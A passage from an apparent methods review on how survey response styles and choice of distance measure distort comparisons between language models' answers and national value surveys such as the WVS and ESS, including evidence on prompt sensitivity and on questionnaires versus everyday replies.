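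A country whose average matches the model's answer can have a larger expected squared distance from the model than a country whose average differs. If the model answers 4, a country where half the people say 3 and half say 5 has the same average as the model, but its expected squared distance is 1. A country where 80% say 3 and 20% say 4 has an average of 3.2, but its expected squared distance is 0.8.

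The distance is smallest when the model's answer a equals the population's mean μ, so a model comes closest to a divided population by answering in the middle. A country's answers can also have a large variance because its people disagree, rather than because of response style. Its greater distance from any single answer would then reflect real differences of opinion.

The result is weaker with absolute differences. Someone who picks each option on a five-point scale with equal probability is on average 1.2 points from a person who says 3, 1.4 from one who says 2 or 4, and 2 from one who says 1 or 5. Wightman and colleagues state more generally that a person's expected closeness to a randomly answering model falls as that person's answers move away from the midpoint. This requires the random answers to be spread over the scale. If the model chose only between 1 and 5, with equal probability,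 it would be 2 points from everybody on average, and people who answer near the midpoint would be no closer to it than anyone else.

The same measure can show roughly how much use of the scale would have to differ to produce the gap of 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria. Suppose all the questions had five options and the models always answered 3, as in the midpoint model that Wightman and colleagues ran on real respondents. Moving a tenth of a country's answers one step further from the middle would then lower its score by about 0.02. Moving two tenths would account for about half the gap, and moving about four tenths would account for all of it. Most of the ten models do not behave like that, so these figures are closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

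### What each measure registers

The table below shows how far the three styles affect the measures that studies of language models use most.

| Measure | Acquiescence | Extreme and midpoint responding |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | Yes, through elevation | Yes, through scatter, though averages hide it where opinion is evenly split |
| Absolute difference | Yes | Yes, with large gaps counting for less than they do after squaring |
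| Wasserstein distance | Yes, as a shift of the whole distribution | Yes, as a difference in width |
| Jensen–Shannon | Yes, whenever it moves people to another option | Yes, most of all when the model picks an endpoint |
| Kullback–Leibler | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, without limit if the model never uses an option that people choose |
| Pearson correlation | No, if agreement always has the high number; otherwise yes | Only slightly |

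Wasserstein distance has its own version of the three-part formula. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves that the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, the version based on squared movements along the scale, is the sum of a location term, a size term and a shape term:

W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

This formula looks the same as the one for profiles, and *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out the parallel with squared error. But the means and spreads here describe how many people gave each answer to a single question, whereas in the profile formula they describe one set of answers across many questions. The correlation ρ also differs, because it compares the two distributions position by position after ordering each from lowest answer to highest, so it is always above zero when both have some spread. "Shape" in this formula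 does not measure which values a country favours. A shift towards agreement appears in the location term, and a habit of choosing endpoints appears in the size term when opinion is divided and partly in the location term when opinion leans one way.

Some researchers use the plain version of the distance, which adds up movements without squaring them. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) covers that version too, with components for differences in location and in variability, so both kinds of response style affect this distance as well.

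When a model gives the same answer in every run, its spread is zero and W² reduces to (a − μ)² + σ², the expected squared difference between the model's answer and a person's. The plain version likewise reduces to the average absolute difference. So for very consistent models, a study that reports a Wasserstein distance measures the same thing as one that averages differences over individuals, and both place divided countries further from the model.

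Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergence ignore the order of the answer options. If a model always picks one endpoint, people who habitually choose the option next to it count as being just as far from the model as people who choose the opposite endpoint.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all answer options, where p is an option's share of people's answers and q is its share of the model's. An option adds a very large amount to the sum when q is close to zero and p is not. If q is exactly zero, the sum is infinite, and researchers have to add a small amount to every option's share to get a usable number.

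In *Probable but Not Valid*, 27% of human answers are at an endpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the model's. This difference alone means the average divergence must be at least 0.44 in natural logarithms, however well the answers match in other respects. Between nations in the WVS, Libovický found divergences of 0.07 for the United States and Britain and 0.44 for Germany and Iran. The comparison is rough because the surveys differ and Libovický doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Still, using endpoints less often may be enough to put a model as far from a nation as two very different nations are from each other.

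The measures often give different results because they respond to different things. Across the models, languages and countries that Libovický tested, squared difference and Kullback–Leibler divergence correlated at only 0.47. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that such changes can worsen the fit to the whole distribution of answers. The variance formula suggests that this could happen when answers move closer to the average, which reduces the typical error for individuals but makes the simulated population more uniform than the real one.

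### How style gets back into correlations

Correlation is the obvious way to avoid these problems. Budescu explains that covariance is independent of a profile's level, and correlation is independent of both its level and its scatter. If a researcher subtracts each respondent's mean and divides by the spread, the squared distance becomes 2(1 − r), so correlation is equivalent to the distance between profiles after level and scatter are removed. In the opening example, that distance is 0 to country E and 2 to country M.

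Correlation is fully protected from a response style only if the style adds the same amount to every answer or stretches them all by the same factor, and a scale with ends doesn't allow that. If someone who would answer 5, 4, 3 and 2 agrees one point more with everything, the first answer has to stay at 5, and the result is 5, 5, 4 and 3, which correlates at 0.94 with the original answers. If someone who prefers endpoints turns 5, 4, 2 and 1 into 5, 5, 1 and 1, the correlation is 0.95. These losses are small compared with the effect of the same habits on squared distance.

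Models that mostly choose the midpoint of the scale cause a different problem. If a model answers 3 to every question, its correlation with any country is undefined. If it answers 3 to all but a few, the correlation depends almost entirely on those few, and switching a single answer from 3 to 4 can change how countries rank by similarity to the model. Correlation also ignores the spread of the answers, so it doesn't show that nearly all of them were at the midpoint.

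A more serious problem comes from re-keying, the routine reversal of answers to statements that oppose a value. Before re-keying, acquiescence (the habit of agreeing readily) raises every answer by about the same amount, which does not affect correlations. After re-keying, it raises the unreversed answers and lowers the reversed ones. Any two respondents who both agree readily then share that pattern.

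In the following example the model and the country have unrelated opinions, and the last two of the four questions need reversing.

| Stage | Model | Country | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without acquiescence | 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Both agree one point more | 4.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 0 |
| Last two questions re-keyed | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.8 |

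Without acquiescence, the correlation would have stayed at zero after re-keying, so the whole 0.8 comes from a shared readiness to agree. Re-keying can also understate the resemblance. If the model and the country had identical opinions, but only the country's people answered one point too far toward agreement, re-keying would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.45. This is also why *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, measures acquiescence before reversing any answers.

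Leaving the numbers alone is no guarantee either, because surveys don't always attach high numbers to agreement. In the ESS, "agree strongly" is 1, while complete trust in an institution is 10. The survey also asks, in three versions, whether large numbers of people using less energy would reduce climate change. In two of them, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 4, the high number means "likely", and in the third, on a scale of 1 to 5, it means "not at all likely". A respondent inclined to say yes would get high numbers on some items and low numbers on others, which has the same effect as re-keying. Budescu calls this dependence on the direction of the scales a clear weakness of correlation, since in much of psychology the direction is arbitrary.

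Correlations can also be high because people everywhere agree about some things. People in almost every country presumably rate family above politics, and a model that has learned this will correlate with all of those countries. Suppose the world's averages on four questions are 4.5, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.5. One country answers 4.8, 3.7, 2.3 and 1.2, and a model answers 4.2, 4.3, 1.7 and 1.8. The model is below the world average wherever the country is above it, and above the average wherever the country is below it, yet their answers correlate at 0.90. After subtracting the world average from both, the correlation is −1.

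This inflation is greatest for countries whose answers stay close to the world average, so it can change the order of a ranking as well as raise all the figures. Pourdavood reduces it by choosing questions on which nations disagree, although differences in scale length between questions can also create a common pattern. A correlation of 0.86 with Germany would be easier to interpret alongside the correlations between Germany and other countries. Libovický provides such a baseline for squared differences, on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, up to 0.024 between Western countries, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

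## The view that response style is part of culture and should not be removed

Some cross-cultural psychologists think response style is part of culture, and that it is a mistake to treat it as interference with the measurement of values. A person who agrees with an interviewer out of courtesy, or avoids strong words because they cause trouble, is doing what people around them do, and such habits are part of what distinguishes one culture from another. On this view, a model that uses the answer scale as people in some country do has something real in common with them, and a researcher who corrects for response style removes that similarity from the comparison.

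### Agreement as a way of communicating

*Acquiescent Response Bias as an Aspect of Cultural Communication Style* (Smith, 2004) concludes that researchers should build acquiescence into their analyses of nations instead of eliminating it. Smith compared national levels of acquiescence across large surveys that had used different questions and different samples. The levels correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7, which would be odd if acquiescence were just noise. Acquiescence on personally relevant questions was high in nations with strong family ties and a wish for more certainty and rules, while acquiescence on questions about other people was high in nations with little concern about uncertainty.

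The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. If a nation's readiness to agree depends on whom the questions are about, the nation has no single level of acquiescence for a model to match. Fischer and colleagues compared 18 national indicators that acquiescence should affect and found an average rank correlation of only 0.096. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) later recommended estimating the effects of response style and controlling for them.

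In *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys*, Jia He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between acquiescence and values. They averaged nine indexes of acquiescence for each country and correlated the result with value scores from five research traditions. The highest correlation, −0.71, was with Inglehart's score for secular values, one of the two axes of the cultural map. People in traditional societies agree more readily, which is consistent with the idea that people agree in order to fit in. Much of the wider pattern reflects wealth, though. After they controlled for the Human Development Index (a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy), nine of the 13 significant correlations between acquiescence and values were no longer significant. The correlation with secular values remained significant, at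 −0.59.

Even that correlation has two possible explanations, and the correlation alone isn't enough to choose between them. Traditional upbringing may make people more agreeable, in which case acquiescence is a sign of traditional values. Or a habit of agreeing may make some countries look more traditional than they are.

The same chapter describes a case in which response style was clearly misleading. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen found that people in southern Europe agreed more readily than people in western Europe, and also reported liking products more and being more likely to buy them. There was no sign that they actually bought more. Their readiness to agree may well have been cultural, but a response style that comes from culture does not necessarily provide evidence about the subject of the question.

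### Turning answers up or down

He and Van de Vijver (2013) proposed in *A general response style factor* that the separate styles share an underlying factor. They studied 548 Dutch nationals and 1,116 immigrants in the Netherlands. Their factor analysis placed extreme responding and socially desirable answers at one end of a single dimension, and midpoint responding and acquiescence at the other. *Toward a unification of acquiescent, extreme, and midpoint response styles* (2014) confirmed a general factor in eight multicountry surveys, both among individuals and among national averages.

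He, Bartram and colleagues (2014), in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, compare the factor to a volume button. Some people amplify their answers and others moderate them, and culture influences which they do. Their data came from six waves of the International Social Survey Programme, which asks mainly about attitudes. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, looked for the same factor in the answers that 152,514 people in 22 countries gave to factual questions, such as how often they read a newspaper. The table gives each style's loading (its correlation with the general factor).

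| Data | Extreme responding | Midpoint responding | Acquiescence | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude surveys, national averages | 0.87 | −0.96 | −0.05 | 55% |
| Attitude surveys, individuals (average of six waves) | 0.70 | −0.78 | −0.35 | 49% to 65% |
| Factual questions, individuals | 0.81 | −0.78 | −0.60 | 51% |

(The national analysis also included socially desirable answering, with a loading of 0.72.)

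Extreme and midpoint responding are clearly opposites here. Acquiescence fits much less well. Among nations it is almost unrelated to the factor, so two nations can be equally emphatic and still differ in how readily they agree. Its negative loading in the attitude surveys may be partly due to how it was defined, because He, Bartram and colleagues counted "agree" as acquiescence but not "strongly agree", and "agree" is the more moderate answer. The 51% of variation that the factor explains is also less impressive than it looks, since one factor would explain a third even if the three styles were completely unrelated.

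He, Bartram and colleagues tested whether the factor reflects anything beyond how people use answer scales. Most personality tests use the same scales as surveys, so they would pick up the same habits. The researchers instead used the OPQ32, a test of personality at work that makes people choose among statements in groups of three, so nobody can agree with everything or pick an endpoint. In national results from 113,480 working adults in 39 countries, nations with more emphatic survey answers were more competitive and more inclined to rely on facts and figures, and less modest, affiliative, democratic, caring and relaxed. These were seven significant correlations out of 32 traits, where chance would produce one or two. In a second analysis, of 184,433 people in 26 countries, competitiveness and reliance on data still predicted emphatic answers after controls for development and individualism.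 The researchers conclude that correcting for response style would remove real differences in personality.

That conclusion holds if the researcher wants to measure personality. But suppose people in competitive countries choose 5, "agree strongly", more often when asked whether gay couples should have the right to adopt. Their answer then reflects both their competitiveness and their view of adoption. A model that also answers 5 would match them partly on competitiveness, if it matched them on anything beyond the number, and that is very different from sharing their view of adoption.

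Other results make it hard to treat the factor as purely cultural. In the factual survey, emphatic answers were more common when there was background noise or a third person in the room. He and van de Vijver (2019), in *Assessment of the General Response Style*, asked students in 12 countries how emphatically they tend to express themselves, and most of these self-descriptions correlated only weakly with how the students used the scales.

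### Moderate answers and dialectical thinking

One explanation for moderate answers in East Asia is dialectical thinking, psychologists' term for a tolerance of beliefs that seem to contradict each other. Several studies have found more of it among East Asians than among North Americans. Someone who thinks this way can see merit in both sides of an argument, and so answers near the middle. The same person may see little conflict between being outgoing and being shy, and agree with both descriptions. An acquiescence index based on balanced items would count this as agreeing regardless of content, even though the person means both answers.

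In *Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, Hamamura, Heine and Paulhus (2008) began with ten statements about self-esteem, each rated from 1 to 5. On average, 1,478 North Americans of European heritage chose the midpoint 1.15 times, 1,618 North Americans of East Asian heritage 1.96 times, and 1,739 students in Japan 2.70 times. But average self-esteem scores also fell from the first group to the third. The Japanese average was 31.1, close to the 30 that a person would score by choosing 3 every time. The Japanese students could have had a moderate response style or middling self-esteem, and these data can't separate the two.

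In the second study, the researchers gave 75 personality items to students at the University of British Columbia, of whom 86 spoke an East Asian language at home and 72 spoke a European language. They kept only the 26 items on which the two groups had similar averages. The East Asian group chose the midpoint an average of 4.91 times, and the European group 3.94 times. The difference is fairly small (0.32 standard deviations), but different averages can't explain it. The East Asian group also distinguished less between opposite descriptions and scored higher on a scale of dialectical thinking (4.11 against 3.87 out of 7), which includes the statement "When I hear two sides of an argument, I often agree with both."

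Dialectical thinking accounts for roughly a quarter of the small difference in midpoint answers. The part of the difference that ran through dialectical thinking was 0.04, and the coefficient for cultural background was still 0.12 once dialectical thinking was in the analysis. The paper therefore goes too far in reporting that dialectical thinking completely explained both differences in style. It bases this claim on the fact that cultural background no longer predicted either of them significantly. The statement about agreeing with both sides also comes close to describing the response style it is supposed to explain.

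Still, the account shows how a midpoint answer could be sincere. If a student in Osaka answers 3 because she thinks both sides have a point, adjusting her answer to remove response style would misrepresent her opinion.

### What uncorrected country scores assume

The usual value scores from the World Values Survey include no term for response style. Researchers combine people's answers as they stand and average them by country. A standard measurement model shows what this takes for granted. Write the answer of person i in country c to question j as

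yᵢⱼ = τⱼ꜀ + λⱼ꜀ηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here η is how strongly the person holds the value, λ is how closely answers to the question follow it, τ is the answer expected when η is zero, and ε is everything else. At the lowest level of measurement invariance, the same questions belong together in every country. At the next level, λ is the same everywhere, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things. They can compare national averages only if τ is also the same everywhere. Acquiescence changes τ, and extreme responding can change both τ and λ.

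A test of invariance can also miss response style. Suppose all the questions are worded in the same direction and have the same λ, and response style adds δ points to each answer in one country. The answers there are τ + δ + λη, which equals τ + λ(η + δ/λ), so the country passes the test and appears to hold the value more strongly by δ/λ.

In 2015 the political scientists Alemán and Woods tested the WVS value scores. According to seminar slides from LCSR (2015), a comparative research laboratory at Russia's Higher School of Economics, they found poor fit and a lack of invariance for both axes of the cultural map and for emancipative values, Welzel's newer index of support for freedom and equality.

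Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reply that critics are applying the wrong standard. They argue that the questions in a value index need not correlate among individuals if national averages relate strongly to the variables the theory predicts. This treats the index as formative, meaning that its questions together define the value, as prices define a cost-of-living index. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, objects that a middling score is then ambiguous, because it could mean tolerance of homosexuality, a belief in children's independence, or a bit of both. Rudnev adds that a researcher who looks for an index that correlates with national income will certainly find one, whatever it measures.

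Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues added a mathematical argument in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published in 2021). On a scale from a to b, the variance of a country's answers can't exceed (μ − a)(b − μ), where μ is its average. On a scale of 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be at most 1.03 in a country that averages 1.12, the lowest national average for acceptance of homosexuality, and at most 4.5 in a country that averages 5.5. The associations between questions will then differ across countries even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. A failed invariance test may therefore reflect only different averages.

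Meuleman and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already deal with averages near the end of a scale. They also argued that checking a score against other national characteristics assumes the score is comparable. Welzel and coauthors maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream*, presenting a proof that the lack of invariance is an artefact of differing averages on scales with fixed endpoints.

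The results on acquiescence partly support the second of Meuleman and colleagues' objections. He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues found that acquiescence correlates at −0.55 with human development and −0.51 with democratisation. If acquiescence lowered some countries' secular scores, it would make those scores better predictors of development and democracy, and the contamination would look like validity. This is less of a concern for self-expression, which correlated with acquiescence at only −0.07. Welzel's side has a good case that failed tests prove little about culture, but high correlations with development don't rule out response style.

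This defence doesn't apply to language models, even if it holds for nations. Welzel and Inglehart justify national scores by what they predict about nations, but a model has no national characteristics, such as a birth rate or a parliament, to predict. A model's position on the cultural map therefore needs other support, such as evidence that the model's advice is consistent with that position.

### A model with the same habit for another reason

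Suppose a company trains a model to avoid taking sides on contested questions. The model then answers 3 to most survey questions, which puts it close to nations with moderate averages. If moderation is part of Japanese culture, does the model have something in common with Japan?

The case for treating response style as culture depends on what accompanies the answers in people. Moderate answers are informative about students in Japan to the extent that they go with a tolerance of contradiction or with norms about how to speak. A Canadian civil servant who answers 3 to every question because the job forbids political opinions does not think like a Japanese student as a result. A neutral language model that gives the same answers is in much the same position.

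The two explanations predict different answers. If a model's moderation resembles dialectical thinking, it should also choose the middle of the scale on harmless subjects and agree with both of two opposed statements. A model with trained neutrality should be moderate about abortion but definite about whether children should brush their teeth. Strictly speaking, this second pattern is not a response style, because the moderation depends on what the question is about.

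A defender could reply that the origin of a habit doesn't matter. Parents train children not to contradict their elders, and the resulting politeness is still cultural. If a model hedges as people in some country do, users there may find it familiar, and for them the resemblance is real. This is a reasonable point, but the hedging would have to appear in conversation as well as on a five-point scale. The earlier evidence covers both for only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which gave many endpoint answers on moral questions but much more tentative advice on the same subjects.

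Sharing a nation's response style would also be only weak evidence that a model resembles that nation in particular. In the data of He, Bartram and colleagues, differences between countries accounted for about 10% of the variation in midpoint responding, and differences within countries accounted for the rest, so a model that favours the midpoint resembles many people everywhere.

The view also does not justify a ranking that mixes style with opinion. In the earlier four-question example, the model was closest to country M by squared distance but shared the opinions of country E. Someone who regards moderation as part of M's culture can say that the model expresses itself as people in M do, but still has to report separately that it shares E's opinions.

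## The view that models' survey answers reveal neither values nor a response style

Sceptics doubt the assumption, shared by all the explanations considered so far, that a model's survey answers are a stable fact about the model. If the answers change when a researcher reorders the options, a finding that the model is closest to Sweden applies only to one prompt, and there is no stable resemblance for shared values or shared scale use to explain. Sceptics also point out that a model can match a nation on each question separately while combining opinions in a way that no nation's people do.

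### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind studies of how close models are to different cultures: stability (a model stays close to a culture when the questions look different but mean the same), extrapolability (closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others) and steerability (a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular culture). They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old.

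The paper's stability test used 180 four-option questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection. The options ran either from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up, and the model had to reply either with a number or with the words of the option. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the shifts between formats were often larger than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114. When both formats have the same number of answers, the paper's formula gives only half the difference between their averages, so the real effect of the format is larger than the reported figures suggest.

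Khan and colleagues also ran a test without any questions about values. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters shifted their preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, but their preference on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) by only 0.015. Varying the number of options from four to six had effects below 0.09. The models also gave different ratings as a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach, but this is weaker evidence of instability because an employer and a coach might reasonably prefer different letters.

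Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, give a better idea of which changes to a prompt make models' answers less consistent. They asked models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families several versions of each question in a set of factual and opinion questions, including some from the WVS. They measured consistency as the share of versions to which a model gave its most common answer.

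| What changed | Consistency, factual questions | Consistency, opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout of the prompt | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Rewording had little effect on the models' answers, but reordering the options changed them substantially. Consistency under reordering was only 0.328, close to the minimum of 0.25 possible with four options. Reordering also changed their answers to factual questions, which suggests that these models were responding to an option's position as much as to its content.

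In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer the ten questions behind the cultural map as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, with the options in both the usual and reversed order. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. With the usual order and English prompts, GPT-4o was best at imitating the Bangladeshi (85) and worst at imitating the American (60). With the order reversed, the Bangladeshi became its worst imitation (62). Across the fifteen combinations of model and country in English, reversal raised ten scores and lowered five, with changes ranging from a gain of 19 points to a loss of 24. With only ten questions, a few changed answers were enough to cause these shifts.

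Kabir and colleagues also turned the questions into statements, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and let the models reply in their own words. GPT-4o then placed each reply on the original scale. One of the two free formats gave the best score in ten of the fifteen English combinations, and the usual format did so in two. Kabir and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice surveys miss much of models' cultural alignment. But two of the four formats were free ones, so chance alone would have favoured them about half the time. (The results for Bengali prompts are best ignored. For all five models, the last three of the four scores repeat the first three English scores, which looks like a copying error.)

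### Asking on behalf of a country

Researchers who name a country in a prompt must also choose how to word it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared four ways of asking. One used only the question, in a local language. The others added "I am from Egypt", told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how someone from Egypt would answer. Four models each answered 101 questions in all four ways for 13 pairings of language and country, for a total of 21,008 responses.

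The study measured how far each answer moved from the model's answer to the bare English question, and how much closer this brought it to the answers of the matching people in the WVS. Both figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved away from people's. The table leaves out "I am from Egypt", whose effects were mostly between those of the local language and "as if from there".

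| Model | Local language: moved | Closer by | As if from there: moved | Closer by | Prediction: moved | Closer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

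The change of language is the best evidence for the sceptics. When the same questions were put in another language, the answers moved by more than a tenth of the scale, and for three of the four models they ended up slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language. The other prompts are weaker evidence, because giving a view and predicting somebody else's are different tasks and there is no reason why the answers should agree.

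The gains in the table are small partly because the study compared a single answer per question with all the answers from the country, and no single answer can be close to all of them when the population is divided.

Khan and colleagues got worse results when they asked their older models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. Using software to tune the prompt on sample answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. National averages lie close together because individual disagreements cancel out, so a real German would probably also be further from the German average than the French average is. A ratio of 1.94 may therefore not be unusual, but 6.14 is harder to explain this way.

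### Opinions that go together

People's opinions on different questions are often correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a stronger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Measures that treat each question separately can't detect such links. Suppose that in one country half the people answer 5 to both questions and half answer 1 to both, while in another half answer 5 to the first and 1 to the second, and half do the reverse. Each question has the same distribution of answers in both countries, so the squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are both zero, even though nobody in the first country gives the same pair of answers as anybody in the second.

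Libovický devised the self-correlation distance to detect such differences. For each population, a researcher correlates the answers to every pair of questions across people and puts the results in a table with one row and one column per question. If A and B are the tables for two populations, the distance is, apart from scaling,

d = √ Σⱼₖ (Aⱼₖ − Bⱼₖ)²

The measure is zero when the same opinions correlate equally strongly in both populations. A single model isn't a population, so Libovický ran the whole questionnaire many times and treated each conversation as one respondent.

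The published distances are useful only for comparison with each other. Setting B to zero in the same formula gives the overall strength of the correlations in a table, which Libovický reports as about 1.66 for people. With 143 questions, each question's correlation with itself would alone bring this to about 12, so the figures must have been rescaled.

The four models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. They answered either with a bare number or after writing out reasons. The table compares their English answers with those of people in the United States.

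| Model and prompt | Squared difference | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, reasons first | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasons first | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasons first | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
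| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasons first | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Pairs of human populations | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.64 to 0.95 |

Mistral came closest to Americans when it gave reasons first. Question by question, its answers differed from theirs by a squared difference of 0.022, which is within the range for pairs of Western countries. But it differed from Americans far more than Iranians do in which opinions go together. Its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the largest distance between human populations was 0.95, for the United States and Iran. Its answers were also more tightly connected than people's, with an overall strength of 2.80.

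Every row in the table exceeds the human range for self-correlation distance. Libovický also describes a paradox in which the setups that best match people's averages often match the links between their opinions worst, and the two measures correlate at −0.39 across all the languages and countries. The comparison with Americans doesn't show this pattern. The two measures correlate at 0.33 over its eight rows, and Mistral's bare numbers had the second-lowest squared difference and the lowest self-correlation distance.

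The low squared difference depended on how the model chose its words. The figures above come from sampling, in which the model picks each word at random from the more probable ones. When Libovický had Mistral take the most probable word every time, its squared difference rose from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran. Even with sampling, the squared difference for Llama 3 took about 100 runs to stabilize, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence took several hundred. Most earlier studies used ten runs or fewer.

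A low squared difference shows that a model's average answers are close to a country's, but this is not enough to show that the model shares the values behind those answers. In people, those values also determine how their answers to different questions correlate.

One objection is that people's answers vary because they differ in religion, age and upbringing, whereas a model's answers vary between runs because of randomness in word choice. Correlations can't be computed from a single American's answers either, but that doesn't mean she has no values. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against using a model as a stand-in for a population than against the claim that the model leans the way Americans do.

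Response style could also produce some of the extra correlation. A model's answers might run high throughout some conversations and low throughout others, perhaps because its early answers influence later ones. If this accounts for a quarter of the variance of every answer, every pair of questions will correlate at 0.25 even if their subjects are unrelated. A habit of scale use that varies between conversations could therefore look like an unusually rigid set of opinions.

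Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability by grouping 65 countries by six dimensions of national culture, then regrouping them using only some of the dimensions. When they used few dimensions, the new groups matched the originals little better than chance. This happened with both the models' imitations of the countries and survey data from people, so it doesn't show that models lack a human structure. It is still a good reason not to call a model Nordic based on its views on two or three topics.

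### Questionnaires and everyday replies

A questionnaire could also give stable results that have little to do with how a model behaves elsewhere. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, drew up two profiles for each of eight open models. One came from standard questionnaires about Schwartz's values and personality. The other came from how likely the model was to produce each of 520 possible replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Earlier research had used ratings from 681 people to link these replies to particular values and traits.

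Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on the model's everyday replies correlated with the two questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. These correlations varied widely between models, from 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 to about −0.1 for the smaller Qwen 3. People's questionnaire results did predict which replies they identified with.

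Song and colleagues think questionnaire items make it too obvious what they measure. When they disguised the items, the models' answers to questions about the same value became less consistent. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain background also shifted its questionnaire answers in line with differences between real people, but had no such effect on the probabilities it assigned to possible replies. This is a serious problem for studies that use such prompts to show that a model can represent different populations. The researchers supplied these replies, however, so the test measures a model's preference among given texts, which may differ from what it would write.

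Other tasks may give steadier results than questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five wordings of the prompt for each task. Scores on Schwartz's questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, while decisions in described situations varied by 2.5%. This supports the sceptics' distrust of questionnaires, but it also suggests that models have consistent tendencies that a better test could measure.

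### Repeated answers and group differences

Khan and colleagues don't regard comparisons with cultures as fundamentally invalid, and they allow that their three assumptions may hold in particular cases. Frontier models are very consistent when the prompt stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its answers to most of Pourdavood's questions, even at the most random setting available. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model's scores varied little over ten runs. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent had no effect on any of the four scales.

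Some recent models are less consistent. In the work of Wightman and colleagues, the share of questions that drew twenty identical answers ranged from 15% for DeepSeek V4 to 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. Consistency also answers only part of the objection, because a model that always picks the first option will give the same answer every time until the options are reordered.

A better reply is that differences between groups can be stable when the scores are not. If the wording of a prompt adds the same amount h to every answer, it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one group's answers from another's, since (a + h) − (b + h) = a − b. There is some evidence that models get such differences roughly right:

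- In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a system trained on survey data answered ESS questions with only the country in the prompt changed. The resulting changes in its answers correlated at 0.655 with the real differences between countries.
- *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated people anticipated the direction of group differences for three of the four divisions it tested. They missed that city residents keep their windows open longer.
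- GPT-5.4 broadly recovered the order of countries on religiosity in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, but it gave India far too much trust in institutions and missed the high trust in China.
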